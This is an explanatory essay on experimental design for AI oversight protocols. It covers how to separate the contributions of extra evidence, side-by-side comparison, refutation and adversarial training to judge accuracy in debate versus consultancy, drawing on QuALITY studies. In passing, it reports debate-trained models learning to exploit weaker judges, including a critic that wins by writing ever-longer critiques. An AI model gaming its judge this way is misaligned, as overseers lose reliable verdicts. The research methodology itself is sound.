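# Designing comparison conditions that show why an AI oversight protocol works

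## What an oversight experiment measures and what it leaves unexplained

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the ability to give a model reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the model reaches human-level performance. Current practice does not ensure this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs that score well. If those people cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. This problem arises even with systems that are not superhuman, because most raters already lack the expertise to check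 the solution to a graduate-level physics problem.

An oversight protocol is a procedure in which a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, evaluates the work of a stronger model, usually with help from strong models. In debate, two speakers defend opposing answers and may reply to each other. In single consultancy, often just called consultancy, one speaker defends an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time. Researchers run both on questions with known answers and compare judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. Judges have usually been more accurate with debate. But debate differs from consultancy in several ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone which difference helped the judge.

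### One question under two protocols

Much of the evidence comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four answer options. Annotators with no time limit then had to agree on a single correct answer to each question, while five others had 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose. Questions that most of the hurried annotators got wrong make up the HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions. These questions were still answerable with careful reading, since the majority vote of fresh readers with unlimited time matched the agreed answer 89.1% of the time.

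Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used such questions in an oversight experiment with human speakers, many of them from New York University's debate team. They kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The speakers had read the story, but the judge could not. In debate, each speaker could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. A consultant, arguing alone, could write and quote twice as much. After every round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue, which carried a small score penalty.

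Their appendix contains one question run both ways, an example they describe as cherry-picked. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science-fiction story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The dataset's answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. The rival answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the debate, the judge began at 50% for each answer. The speaker for the wrong answer had a good quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The speaker for the right answer quoted a later report that the Cubans, by then under arrest, blamed a "fat little Russian" for framing them. After one round the judge gave the wrong answer 70% and asked whether that Russian was Pashkov. The speaker for the right answer then quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat. In the third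 round, the same speaker pointed out that the conversation the opponent had quoted came before the arrests, and cited a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99% for the right answer, noting that the other side had contested none of this evidence.

In the consultancy, the only speaker argued for the wrong answer. Over eleven turns, the consultant quoted far more of the story, including its opening and its ending. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest speaker would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrests but left out the complaint about framing and the planted invoice. The judge ended up giving the wrong answer a 60% probability, noting that evidence "could be being hidden".

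### Known answers and artificial gaps

The researchers had to know why Pashkov sold the guns in order to score the judge. Bowman and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this design, which they call sandwiching, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people use the model under some protocol, without expert help, and the experts take part only at the end, to grade the result. A dataset with agreed answers can replace the experts, which makes the experiment much cheaper.

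The correct answers in an oversight experiment are for measurement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate on mathematics problems and deliberately kept the correct answers out of that training. They point out that where such labels exist, one would use them directly instead of a judge.

Experimenters also have to create the gap in ability between speaker and judge artificially, since a present-day judge may be able to answer the question alone. One method is a hidden-passage task, in which the speakers see the source text and the judge sees only what they quote. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used this method with language models as speakers in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and acknowledged that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information.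 In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the method a proxy, adopted because repeatable settings for sandwiching are hard to devise.

The other method shows everyone the same material and uses a weaker judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, chose this for most of their nine tasks, arguing that superhuman systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the choice of method affected how debate compared with an unaided judge, who answers with no help from a stronger model. It clearly beat the unaided judge only where the judge could not see the source article, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

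More recent results are also mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid no text and had a strong model argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Weaker models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some got worse. Such mixed results would be surprising if debate helped judges in one simple way.

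### The 2018 argument for refutation

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as an oversight protocol in which two agents are trained against each other in a zero-sum game, and a human judge rewards whichever gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In the paper's example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent picks the most damaging reply available, so the judge sees one short line of argument in place of the whole tree of possible arguments.

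They backed this with an analogy from complexity theory. Let H be a judge that can check a statement in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. If one speaker offers an answer x to a question q, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which ask whether any answer passes the check. An opponent's reply y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so an answer stands only if no reply defeats it. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With enough turns and optimal play, these replies let the same limited judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

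Irving and colleagues said that this was only an analogy and that their central claim needed testing. They also suggested the hidden-information design, in which the players know more than the judge instead of thinking better, and tried a small version of it. A judge network had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was correct 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. Two things changed at once between these conditions, because informed players chose the pixels and those players opposed each other.

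### Four candidate causes

When debate beats consultancy, the cause may be refutation, which was the point of the debate proposal, but it may also be extra information, side-by-side comparison or adversarial training pressure. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate and added conditions meant to separate these possible causes, which lead to quite different expectations about stronger models and harder tasks.

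Debate may work by giving the judge extra information, because the judge gets evidence for both answers. In the debate about Pashkov, somebody had a reason to mention the planted invoice, but in the consultancy nobody did. If this is why debate works, it should help most when the judge lacks facts and much less when the judge already has them. A stronger model may find better evidence, but that is little use when the judge has to assess a difficult proof that already shows every step. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, interpret the earlier QuALITY results partly this way, because debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence.

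Side-by-side comparison changes the judge's task even if the evidence stays the same. A judge who finds every confident speech fairly convincing can still notice that one is better than another. Someone reading the two accounts of Pashkov together might see that only one explained the arrests, even if neither speaker had mentioned the other. If the benefit comes from this kind of comparison, greater skill at rebuttal adds little. The benefit depends on the better case looking better to the judge, so it fades on questions where a strong model can make the wrong answer look just as good.

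Refutation is a speaker's reply to a specific claim by the other side, such as pointing out that the arms sale came before the arrests. It leads to the most hopeful prediction. Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between more proficient models to produce more accurate verdicts, provided that the models get better at refuting as they get better at arguing. Refutation should also help on harder tasks, because a judge may be able to follow an objection without being able to think of it, though at some point the objections will be too hard to follow. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that the model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, and that an additional round of debate made up for this. This result is consistent with refutation helping the judge, but it is not decisive, because another round also gives the judge more information.

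Adversarial training pressure acts before the judge reads anything. A model that loses reward whenever an opponent exposes an unsupported claim may learn to stop making such claims, and its speeches could then be more reliable even when no opponent answers them. If this is the main reason debate helps, models with no debate training should show little benefit, and the benefit should grow as training proceeds. Whether the benefit lasts on harder tasks depends heavily on the judge, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer than training a single speaker did. But in their preliminary runs with no word limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers.

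The cause matters because a developer who relied on debate would use it on questions without known answers, with models stronger than any in the experiments, and nobody could then measure whether the judge was still right. The developer would need some explanation of why debate had helped before, and a reason to think it still applied. If debate had helped because the judge could compare two statements, they could be written separately and a live exchange would waste money, but there would be no reason to expect the protection to grow as models became stronger. If it had helped because the debaters refuted each other, cutting the replies to save money would remove the safeguard.

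A version of this question comes up in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is much like the judge in a consultancy. The real cause determines whether that person would do better with a search engine, a second opinion or an argument between two models.

### Why one comparison cannot settle it

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what changes. To ablate part of an oversight protocol, researchers run two versions of the experiment, called conditions, that differ in only one feature of what the judge sees or how the speakers train. The difference in outcome between the conditions, called a contrast, estimates what that feature contributes.

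Comparing debate with single consultancy is a poor ablation because the two protocols differ in several ways at once. Michael and colleagues found that judges were 84% accurate in human debate and 74% accurate in human consultancy, and all four explanations predict a gap in that direction. The debate judges had evidence for both answers, could compare the cases directly, and read replies. The debaters prepared their arguments knowing that an opponent would answer, and most had practised doing so in competition, although no model training was involved. The choice of baseline may also explain part of the gap, since critics think that making a consultant defend a wrong answer half of the time handicaps consultancy. The result is good evidence that something about debate helped these judges, but it provides little evidence for any one explanation over the others.

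Elasky and colleagues used code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's performance. This is evidence against the value of a prolonged exchange, but less clear evidence against the value of refutation, because the critic had already seen the proposed answer and could attack it in its opening statement. The models also had no debate training, so the experiment doesn't show what a model might learn from training with rebuttals.

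## Building a sequence of conditions that differ by one feature

Testing the claim that debate works because the speakers refute each other requires a prediction about two conditions. One way to get one is to compare a full debate with a version that removes the replies but keeps the same speakers, opening statements, questions and judge. If the claim is true, A(debate) − A(debate without replies) should be greater than zero, where A is judge accuracy. Keeping everything else the same is difficult, because removing the replies also removes any new quotations in them.

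Each of the other explanations also implies a difference between two conditions. If extra information is the cause, accuracy should rise when the judge gets arguments for both answers instead of one, even if the judge reads them separately. If comparing the arguments is the cause, accuracy should rise further when the same two arguments appear side by side. If training pressure is the cause, speakers trained against an opponent should help the judge more than speakers trained alone, even when they can't reply to each other.

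Arnesen and colleagues arranged contrasts like these into a sequence in which each condition keeps the previous one's features and adds something. They took single consultancy from earlier work and invented two conditions to go between it and debate. The table adds an unaided judge as a starting point.

| Condition | Arguments for both sides | Both in one view | Replies possible | Trained against an opponent | Accuracy in Arnesen and colleagues |
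|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge | No | No | No | No speakers | Not in their sequence |
| Single consultancy | No | No | No | No | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Yes | No | No | No | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Yes | Yes | No | No | 75% |
| Debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 77% |

In ensembled consultancy, the judge scores two single consultancies on the same question, one for each answer, without seeing them together. The experimenter then averages the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches in one transcript and gives one verdict, but neither consultant has seen what the other wrote.

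Defining a condition by its row in such a table is safer than defining it by its name. Elasky and colleagues also ran a condition called double consultancy, on programming problems. Their two consultants each produced and defended an answer, and the judge ruled on each answer separately. The two answers could be the same. That condition tests whether a second one-sided transcript makes up for the lack of a critic, and it has little to do with comparing opposed arguments. Conversely, the "arguments present" condition in *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study with human judges, is close to double consultancy despite its different name.

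### The 2024 experiment

The speakers in the Arnesen experiment were copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, in a version that could read a whole story. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned (trained further) on human verdicts. Both models are now far behind the best available, so the experiment's design is of more lasting interest than its exact percentages.

The hidden-passage task used 433 questions from the HARD part of QuALITY, excluding any that appeared in the researchers' training transcripts or shared a story with one that did. Every speaker gave two speeches. In debate, the speakers wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then each wrote a second after reading both openings. A consultant's second speech gave more arguments for the same answer. The judge named a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%, and a verdict counted as correct if the right answer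 got more than half of the probability. Unlike the human judges in the original consultancy experiment, this judge could not ask questions.

The accuracies in the table are averages over checkpoints, copies of the speaker saved at different points in its training. The nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate divides into steps of four, three and two points. The first two steps, which total seven points, occur before anyone can reply to anyone else, and Arnesen and colleagues concluded that exposure to information mattered more than refutation. A two-point step could be noise, but even if all four accuracies were exact, each step would still have more than one possible explanation.

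The sequence also lacks its bottom step, an unaided judge answering the same questions. A judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, but a capable model may do better than that from the wording of the question. Without the unaided condition, nobody can tell how much of the 68% came from the consultant, or whether consultants arguing for wrong answers did more harm than the others did good.

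### From one score to two

Suppose a judge is too trusting. After reading the consultant who defends the right answer, it gives that answer a probability of 0.8. In a separate reading, it gives the wrong answer 0.7 after reading the consultant who defends that one. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the judge sides with the consultant each time. It is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy under single consultancy is 50%.

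Ensembled consultancy converts both scores to probabilities for the same answer and averages them. The right answer gets 0.8 from one reading and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 from the other. The average is 0.55, so the combined verdict is correct. If every question went this way, accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%, even though the judge had read the same speeches and given them the same scores.

More generally, let a be the judge's score for the consultant who is right and b its score for the consultant who is wrong. The judge gets both single consultancies right only if a is above 0.5 and b is below 0.5. The ensembled verdict is correct whenever (a + 1 − b)/2 is above 0.5, which simplifies to a > b. If the judge adds the same amount of undeserved trust to both scores, the ensembled verdict doesn't change.

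Leaving ties aside, ensembling can change accuracy only on questions where the judge believed both consultants or neither. Single consultancy always scores exactly half on these questions. If they made up 40% of the total, for example, a gain of four percentage points would mean that the right answer got the higher score on 60% of them.

Arnesen and colleagues expected ensembling to correct errors of this sort. They also gave a second reason, which is that a judge may be uncertain about most speeches but recognise an ironclad case for the right answer when it appears. They emphasised this second reason when they interpreted the result, attributing much of the gap between debate and single consultancy to "asymmetric strength of evidence". Their numbers don't show which reason accounts for the four points.

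They had tried to remove the judge's bias beforehand by fine-tuning it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were right. After fine-tuning, it agreed with the least-trained consultant only 36% of the time, and with the fully trained one about half the time. If each question was run for both answers, a 36% rate means the judge disbelieved both consultants on at least 28% of the questions. So some of the gain at the early checkpoints probably came from overcoming the judge's scepticism.

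But an unbiased judge also gains from a second score, because the second speech provides more evidence. Suppose that a consultant's score rises by s when the consultant is right and falls by s when the consultant is wrong, and that each score also contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two scores then has a signal of 2s, but the standard deviation of its error is only √2σ. If the errors are normally distributed, and s and σ are the same on every question, a judge who is 68% accurate on single consultancies would be about 75% accurate after ensembling. Real questions are less uniform than this, and the actual figure was 72%. Still, extra evidence alone could produce a gain of this size, as could bias correction alone in the earlier example.

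An easily added condition would help to separate the two. The experimenter could keep single consultancy but move the cut-off for believing a consultant to the level at which the judge believes half of the consultants on other questions. In the invented case above, a cut-off of 0.75 gives 100% accuracy without pairing any scores. If ensembling still did better than single consultancy with an adjusted cut-off, a general tendency to trust or distrust consultants could not explain the difference. A bias specific to certain questions still could, for instance where the story is so confusing that any confident answer sounds plausible.

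### From two readings to one

The step from ensembled to double consultancy changes less on the speakers' side than any other step in the sequence. The same consultant model writes under the same instructions, and it cannot adapt its speeches to whether the judge will read them alone or beside another set. The three-point gain must therefore come from the judge's side.

An example in the paper suggests how a judge can use both speeches. The question is why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling together. One answer is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other is that they hope to make money. The speaker arguing for colonisation quotes a family member's plan to build up a good-sized community and have many children. The speaker arguing for money quotes the grandfather's complaint that his relatives are waiting to inherit the hundred million dollars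 he made. Each quotation gives its answer some support on its own, but a judge who sees both can ask, without being prompted, which one describes a purpose for the journey and which one describes a fortune that already exists.

In that case the judge is thinking of some of the objections that an opponent would raise in a debate. The three points measure what comparison adds without replies, so they may include the effect of these objections. A stronger judge might therefore gain more from double consultancy, and the replies might then add less. On a harder task, where the judge cannot find the objections, the split between comparison and replies could be quite different.

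The judge's side also changes in ways the table doesn't show. Ensembled consultancy averages two verdicts, which usually reduces random error, while double consultancy relies on one. The benefit of a single view may therefore be somewhat larger than three points. The judge also needs different instructions for a different transcript, and these could raise or lower accuracy.

Comparison can do harm in other settings. Kenton and colleagues tried training a model on mathematics problems by showing the judge two of its solutions side by side and rewarding the preferred one. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In double consultancy, exactly one of the two answers is right, so a preference for the better case is somewhat related to which answer is true. Two solutions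 to the same problem may both be right or both be wrong, which leaves the judge to choose on style or presentation. Their experiment also used the comparison as a training reward, which rewards the model for learning whatever style the judge likes.

### From double consultancy to debate

The last row of the table (debate) differs from the row above it (double consultancy) in two columns. Debaters can reply, and they have been trained to win against an opponent. The speakers in double consultancy have been trained to win single consultancies, and the experimenter pairs them only for testing. Arnesen and colleagues state that ensembled and double consultancy are evaluation methods with no training procedure of their own.

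The two-point gain is therefore the combined effect of replies and training. The replies might account for both points and the training for none, or the reverse. The two could also have opposite effects. For example, weak rebuttals in the second speech might lower the judge's accuracy by one point while better habits learned in training raise it by three. Arnesen and colleagues first took the small gap as a sign that the debaters were not refuting each other effectively or that the judge was not benefiting from the refutations. They later suggested that training might account for the gap. The 75% and 77% results are consistent with both explanations.

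They also ran a one-turn version, in which debaters cannot reply to each other. With one turn, debate and double consultancy present the same kind of transcript and differ only in how the speakers were trained. In the table's terms, one-turn debate has a yes in every column except the one for replies. Including it lets the experimenter add training first and replies second, instead of both at once.

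Even this would not isolate the effect of replies, because allowing them also changes how much evidence the judge sees. Debaters can use their second speech for rebuttal or new evidence, and the consultants' instructions explicitly asked for new material in theirs. The trained debaters quoted the story far more than the trained consultants did, so a "yes" under "arguments for both sides" does not show the difference in the amount of evidence.

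The "no" under replies also needs qualifying, because the consultants' instructions named the rival answer and told them to criticise it. A judge in double consultancy therefore reads criticism of both answers, and even a judge in single consultancy reads criticism of the alternative. But the consultants cannot answer an opponent's specific claim or explain away a quotation they have not seen. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore doesn't measure any benefit from general criticism of the other answer, since the baseline already includes it.

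### What depends on the order

The size of each feature's contribution can depend on the order in which the features are added. The sequence can still look like a complete account, because the contributions always add up to the whole gap. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper, describes the same procedure for investment returns, which starts from a baseline, switches the features on one at a time, and attributes each change in performance to the latest feature. In one of its examples, the first of two features gets all the credit and the second gets none. This happens whenever either feature would have been enough alone, so reversing the order gives all the credit to the other feature.

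Something similar may affect the step from single to ensembled consultancy. Fine-tuning the judge and comparing two scores can each reduce the judge's bias. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned first, so ensembling had less bias left to correct. With the original GPT-4-Turbo as judge, which sided with most consultants, the same step might have added much more than four points, and a reader would have concluded that hearing both sides was the main benefit of debate.

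Order dependence has been measured in AI agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to a language model, including access to tools, instructions to reason step by step, and prompts to reflect on its own work. It repeated key combinations ten times on a question-answering task scored from 0 to 1. Adding reflection to a small model that had only tools lowered its average score from 0.233 to 0.193. But when the model already had both tools and step-by-step reasoning, adding reflection raised the average slightly, from 0.215 to 0.220. A researcher could therefore conclude that reflection is harmful or harmless, depending on whether they added it before or after step-by-step reasoning. Interactions did not dominate the results, however. A formula that added up one fixed effect per component accounted for about 92% of the variation across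 the 32 combinations, largely because tools mattered much more than any other component.

In oversight experiments too, the effect of one feature can depend on another. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, an extra round of debate helped a weakened judge but gave no advantage in preliminary runs with the normal judge. Michael and colleagues found that judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy when the speakers were human, but not when the speakers were AIs (78% in debate and 80% in consultancy). This is probably because the AI consultants were much less convincing than people when defending a wrong answer.

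Elasky and colleagues varied both the judge and its instructions while keeping the speeches fixed. They scored verdicts on programming problems with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. With the smaller judge, debate led open consultancy by 0.140. Simpler instructions reduced the lead to 0.073, a larger judge reduced it to 0.033, and both changes together reduced it to about 0.02. Debate's score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.820. The critic's contribution therefore depended on how well the judge performed without one.

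The steps in the Arnesen sequence also vary with the difficulty of the questions. The researchers called a question easy if the debate model, before it was trained to win debates, chose the right answer when asked which side it wanted to defend. About two thirds of the questions were easy. Subtracting the reported accuracies within each group gives the following steps, in percentage points.

| Step | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
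|---|---|---|---|
| Single to ensembled consultancy | 4 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Ensembled to double consultancy | 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Double consultancy to debate | 2 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

Debate adds almost nothing to double consultancy on easy questions, but on hard ones it adds more than either of the other steps. This pattern may not be reliable, because there were only about 150 hard questions, but it is the opposite of the overall result. The overall ranking depends partly on the mix of easy and hard questions, and the hard ones are closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for. It would therefore be premature to conclude from the averages that replies and adversarial training contribute least.

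### Crossing the features instead

In a factorial design, the experimenter doesn't have to choose an order for the features. They run every combination, then compare all the conditions that have a feature with all those that lack it. Psychotherapy researchers have a similar problem, since a course of therapy combines several techniques and a trial of the whole course doesn't show which of them helped. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* proposes replacing trials that remove components with trials that test every combination of them. Three components of therapy for depression, each present or absent, give eight groups of patients.

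The following invented example crosses the two features that change together in the last step of the Arnesen sequence. The judge always sees arguments for both answers together. The entries are judge accuracies.

| Invented accuracies | Speakers trained alone | Speakers trained against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No replies | 70% | 72% |
| Replies allowed | 68% | 78% |

Going directly from double consultancy, at the top left, to debate, at the bottom right, would show an eight-point gain but not how much each feature contributed. With an intermediate condition of trained speakers without replies, training would appear to add two points and replies six. With an intermediate condition of replies between speakers trained alone, replies would appear to lower the score by two points and training to raise it by ten. Both calculations are correct and draw on the same four numbers.

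With all four conditions, the experimenter can calculate a main effect for each feature, which is its average effect across the levels of the other. The main effect of replies is the average of −2 and +6, or two points, and the main effect of training is the average of +2 and +10, or six points. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of replies, 6 − (−2) = 8 points. In this invented example, replies help only when the speakers have learned how to use them. A report that gave only the main effects would also be misleading, because the two-point effect of replies is not accurate for either trained or untrained speakers.

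The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, extends averaging over orders to more features. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses it to explain why two runs of a bank's forecasting model disagree. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The contributions still add up to the total gap, and they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of order. In the two-by-two example, the Shapley values are the same as the main effects, two points for replies and six for training. They divide the interaction equally between the features, but this is a convention for sharing credit and adds no information about how the judge reached its verdicts.

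Factorial designs also use data efficiently. *Optimizing cognitive-behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorder*, the plan for a trial with four components and 16 conditions, notes that every estimate draws on all the participants, because half of them receive each component. With 100 verdicts in each of the four cells above, the main effect of replies compares 200 verdicts with 200, whereas a single step in a sequence would compare 100 with 100. The advantage is smaller if the experimenter wants a precise estimate of the interaction, which is often the interesting part in oversight research.

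The four features in the table of conditions can't be fully crossed, though. Six of the 16 combinations are impossible because, without arguments for both sides, there is nothing to place in one view and no opposing speech to reply to. Some of the remaining ten are odd. For example, speakers could read and answer each other while the judge scored each side's speeches separately, but each reply would reveal part of the opponent's case, so the judge's readings of the two sides would no longer be independent.

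Because some combinations of features cannot exist, researchers also cannot save money in the usual way, by running only a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding system with eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the main effects would not be mixed up with interactions between pairs. For the four features of debate, either of the two standard halves would contain three impossible conditions. Two components in the coding study also used the same checking tool, so the estimated effect of one partly included the effect of the other. If consultants already criticise the rival answer, their criticism overlaps with replies in the same way.

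A baseline with every feature removed needs similar care. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) crossed three tools for translating mathematics into a proof-checking language, and used an ordinary one-shot answer as the no-tools condition, on the grounds that an agent without tools amounts to the same thing. In an oversight experiment, an unaided judge is a reasonable version of "no arguments for either side", but the judge also loses the quotations, the warning that a speaker may be lying, and a lot of text to think about.

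In practice, the best design is probably a mixture of a sequence and a crossed design. An unaided judge, single consultancy and ensembled consultancy can form a sequence, because each later feature needs the earlier ones. Once the judge sees both sides together, replies and training can be crossed in four conditions, as in the invented example, making seven conditions in total. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained both kinds of speaker, so adding the two missing conditions for two-turn speeches would have required new transcripts and verdicts but no further training. The condition in which consultants reply to an opponent is awkward, because their training to win consultancies did not prepare them for it. Poor replies would show that these speakers could not refute each other, but not whether good refutation helps a judge.

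## Measuring how much comes from extra information

On a hidden-passage task, the judge can do little more than guess until someone quotes the story. Any procedure that shows the judge relevant sentences should raise accuracy, whether they come from two debaters, one consultant or a search tool. Comparing debate with an unaided judge on such a task therefore doesn't show how much the arguing helped, if at all.

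### The floor, the ceiling and the share between them

Two extra conditions show how much there was to gain. An unaided judge sets the floor. A judge of the same kind who reads the whole source and answers alone sets the ceiling. Khan and colleagues used both in 2024 and reported what share of the distance each protocol covered, with a formula from research on training strong models under weak supervision:

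share of gap recovered = (protocol − unaided) ÷ (full access − unaided)

The language-model judge was 48% accurate unaided, 75.6% accurate with debate and 92.5% accurate with the full story. Debate therefore closed (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5, or 62%, of the gap between judging unaided and judging with the full story. Single consultancy, at 54% accuracy, closed only 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate's reported share was about 60%.

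The 48% is no better than chance with two options, so the judge could not recall the stories or guess the answers from the wording of the questions. Any accuracy above chance therefore came from the speakers. The formula measures how much the speakers helped but not how, so a verdict that rests on one decisive quotation counts the same as one that rests on a rebuttal.

The human results show how much the formula depends on an accurate ceiling. Human judges were 60% accurate unaided, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Khan and colleagues did not test people with full access, and instead cited the 89% that the QuALITY paper reported for readers of the HARD questions. With that ceiling, debate recovered 97% of the gap. But Khan and colleagues expected the true ceiling to be higher, because those readers had chosen among four options instead of two, and because their own study kept only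 questions that every unhurried annotator got right. A ceiling of 95% lowers debate's share to 80%, and a ceiling of 100% lowers it to 70%. The floor is also uncertain, because it came from a separate experiment with 24 questions, while the debate result came from 47 different ones.

The share also becomes unstable when the gap is small. If an unaided judge scores 80% and a judge with the source scores 84%, one more correct verdict in every hundred adds 25 percentage points to the share recovered. If the protocol makes the judge less accurate, the share is negative. It is best to report the underlying accuracies alongside the share.

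### What the 2024 QuALITY experiment controlled

Khan and colleagues tried to give debate and consultancy equal amounts of text. They capped every transcript at 900 words over three rounds because language-model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. A consultant could write 300 words a round and each debater 150. They introduced this rule partway through their human trials to check whether debate had been winning because its transcripts were longer, and debate still won with the cap in place.

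A debate and a consultancy with the same total length still contain different amounts of evidence for each answer. Under the cap, a debate contains up to 450 words for each side, while a consultancy contains up to 900 words for one side and none for the other. An experimenter can't match both the total and the amount per answer when comparing one speaker with two, but can run consultancy with limits of both 450 and 900 words. If neither version matches debate's results, the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference.

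Other evidence from the same paper suggests that the amount of text matters less than whether the judge sees the right passage. In one human trial, arguments were 80–110 words long in one condition and 300–350 in another. When judges only read the debates, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all the trials with GPT-4 debaters, including both of these conditions. Arnesen and colleagues likewise found their judge equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, although the two-turn debates showed it more material.

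The judges' mistakes were mostly about evidence. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts, out of 953, in their main human test. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the debate errors, the debater for the right answer chose poor quotations, and in 26% that debater failed to respond adequately to the opponent (one error could have several causes). In a survey after an early trial, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations.

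This complicates the paper's best-known result, that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. To vary persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues used different models and had them write up to 32 versions of an argument, from which another model picked the most convincing. They saw the trend as encouraging for training models to win debates. But stronger debaters also used more and longer quotations that matched the text, so some of the apparent benefit of persuasiveness may come from better quoting. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying persuasiveness while keeping the quotations fixed.

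### Quotations without arguments

An appendix to the same paper contains the most direct comparison of evidence with argument. Khan and colleagues ran both debate and consultancy with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. GPT-4-Turbo was both the speaker and the judge. With the unaided judge, who gets neither quotations nor arguments, these conditions make a complete two-by-two design.

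The judge was most accurate with quotations only, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments only. Khan and colleagues concluded that free prose makes the speaker with the wrong answer more persuasive. They kept quotations with arguments as their main setting because it is more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

This result weakens the case that debate works through argument. Kenton and colleagues (2024) read it the same way and suggested that most of the accuracy on QuALITY came from quote verification rather than argumentation. They added that human overseers of superhuman systems may have no such tool.

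The quotation-only condition removes the debaters' prose but leaves much of the contest between them. Each debater still chose quotations to help one answer and had seen the opponent's earlier choices, so a debater could refute the other side with a quotation. In the debate about Pashkov, for example, quoting the passage about the planted invoice would have damaged the other side's case without any commentary. To remove the contest as well, the experimenter would have to collect all the quotations before either side saw the other's.

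The arguments-only condition is also hard to interpret. A speaker who can't quote can still describe what happens in the story, so the judge still receives information but can't check it. Khan and colleagues warn that a debater without verified quotations could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct. Low accuracy in this condition may therefore come from the judge's inability to check claims, and the same arguments might be useful to a judge who could. One way to test this is to allow quotations but remove the mark that certifies them as genuine. The difference in accuracy between certified and uncertified quotations would measure how much verification adds, apart from the quotations' content.

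### Why the 2022 experiments found no benefit

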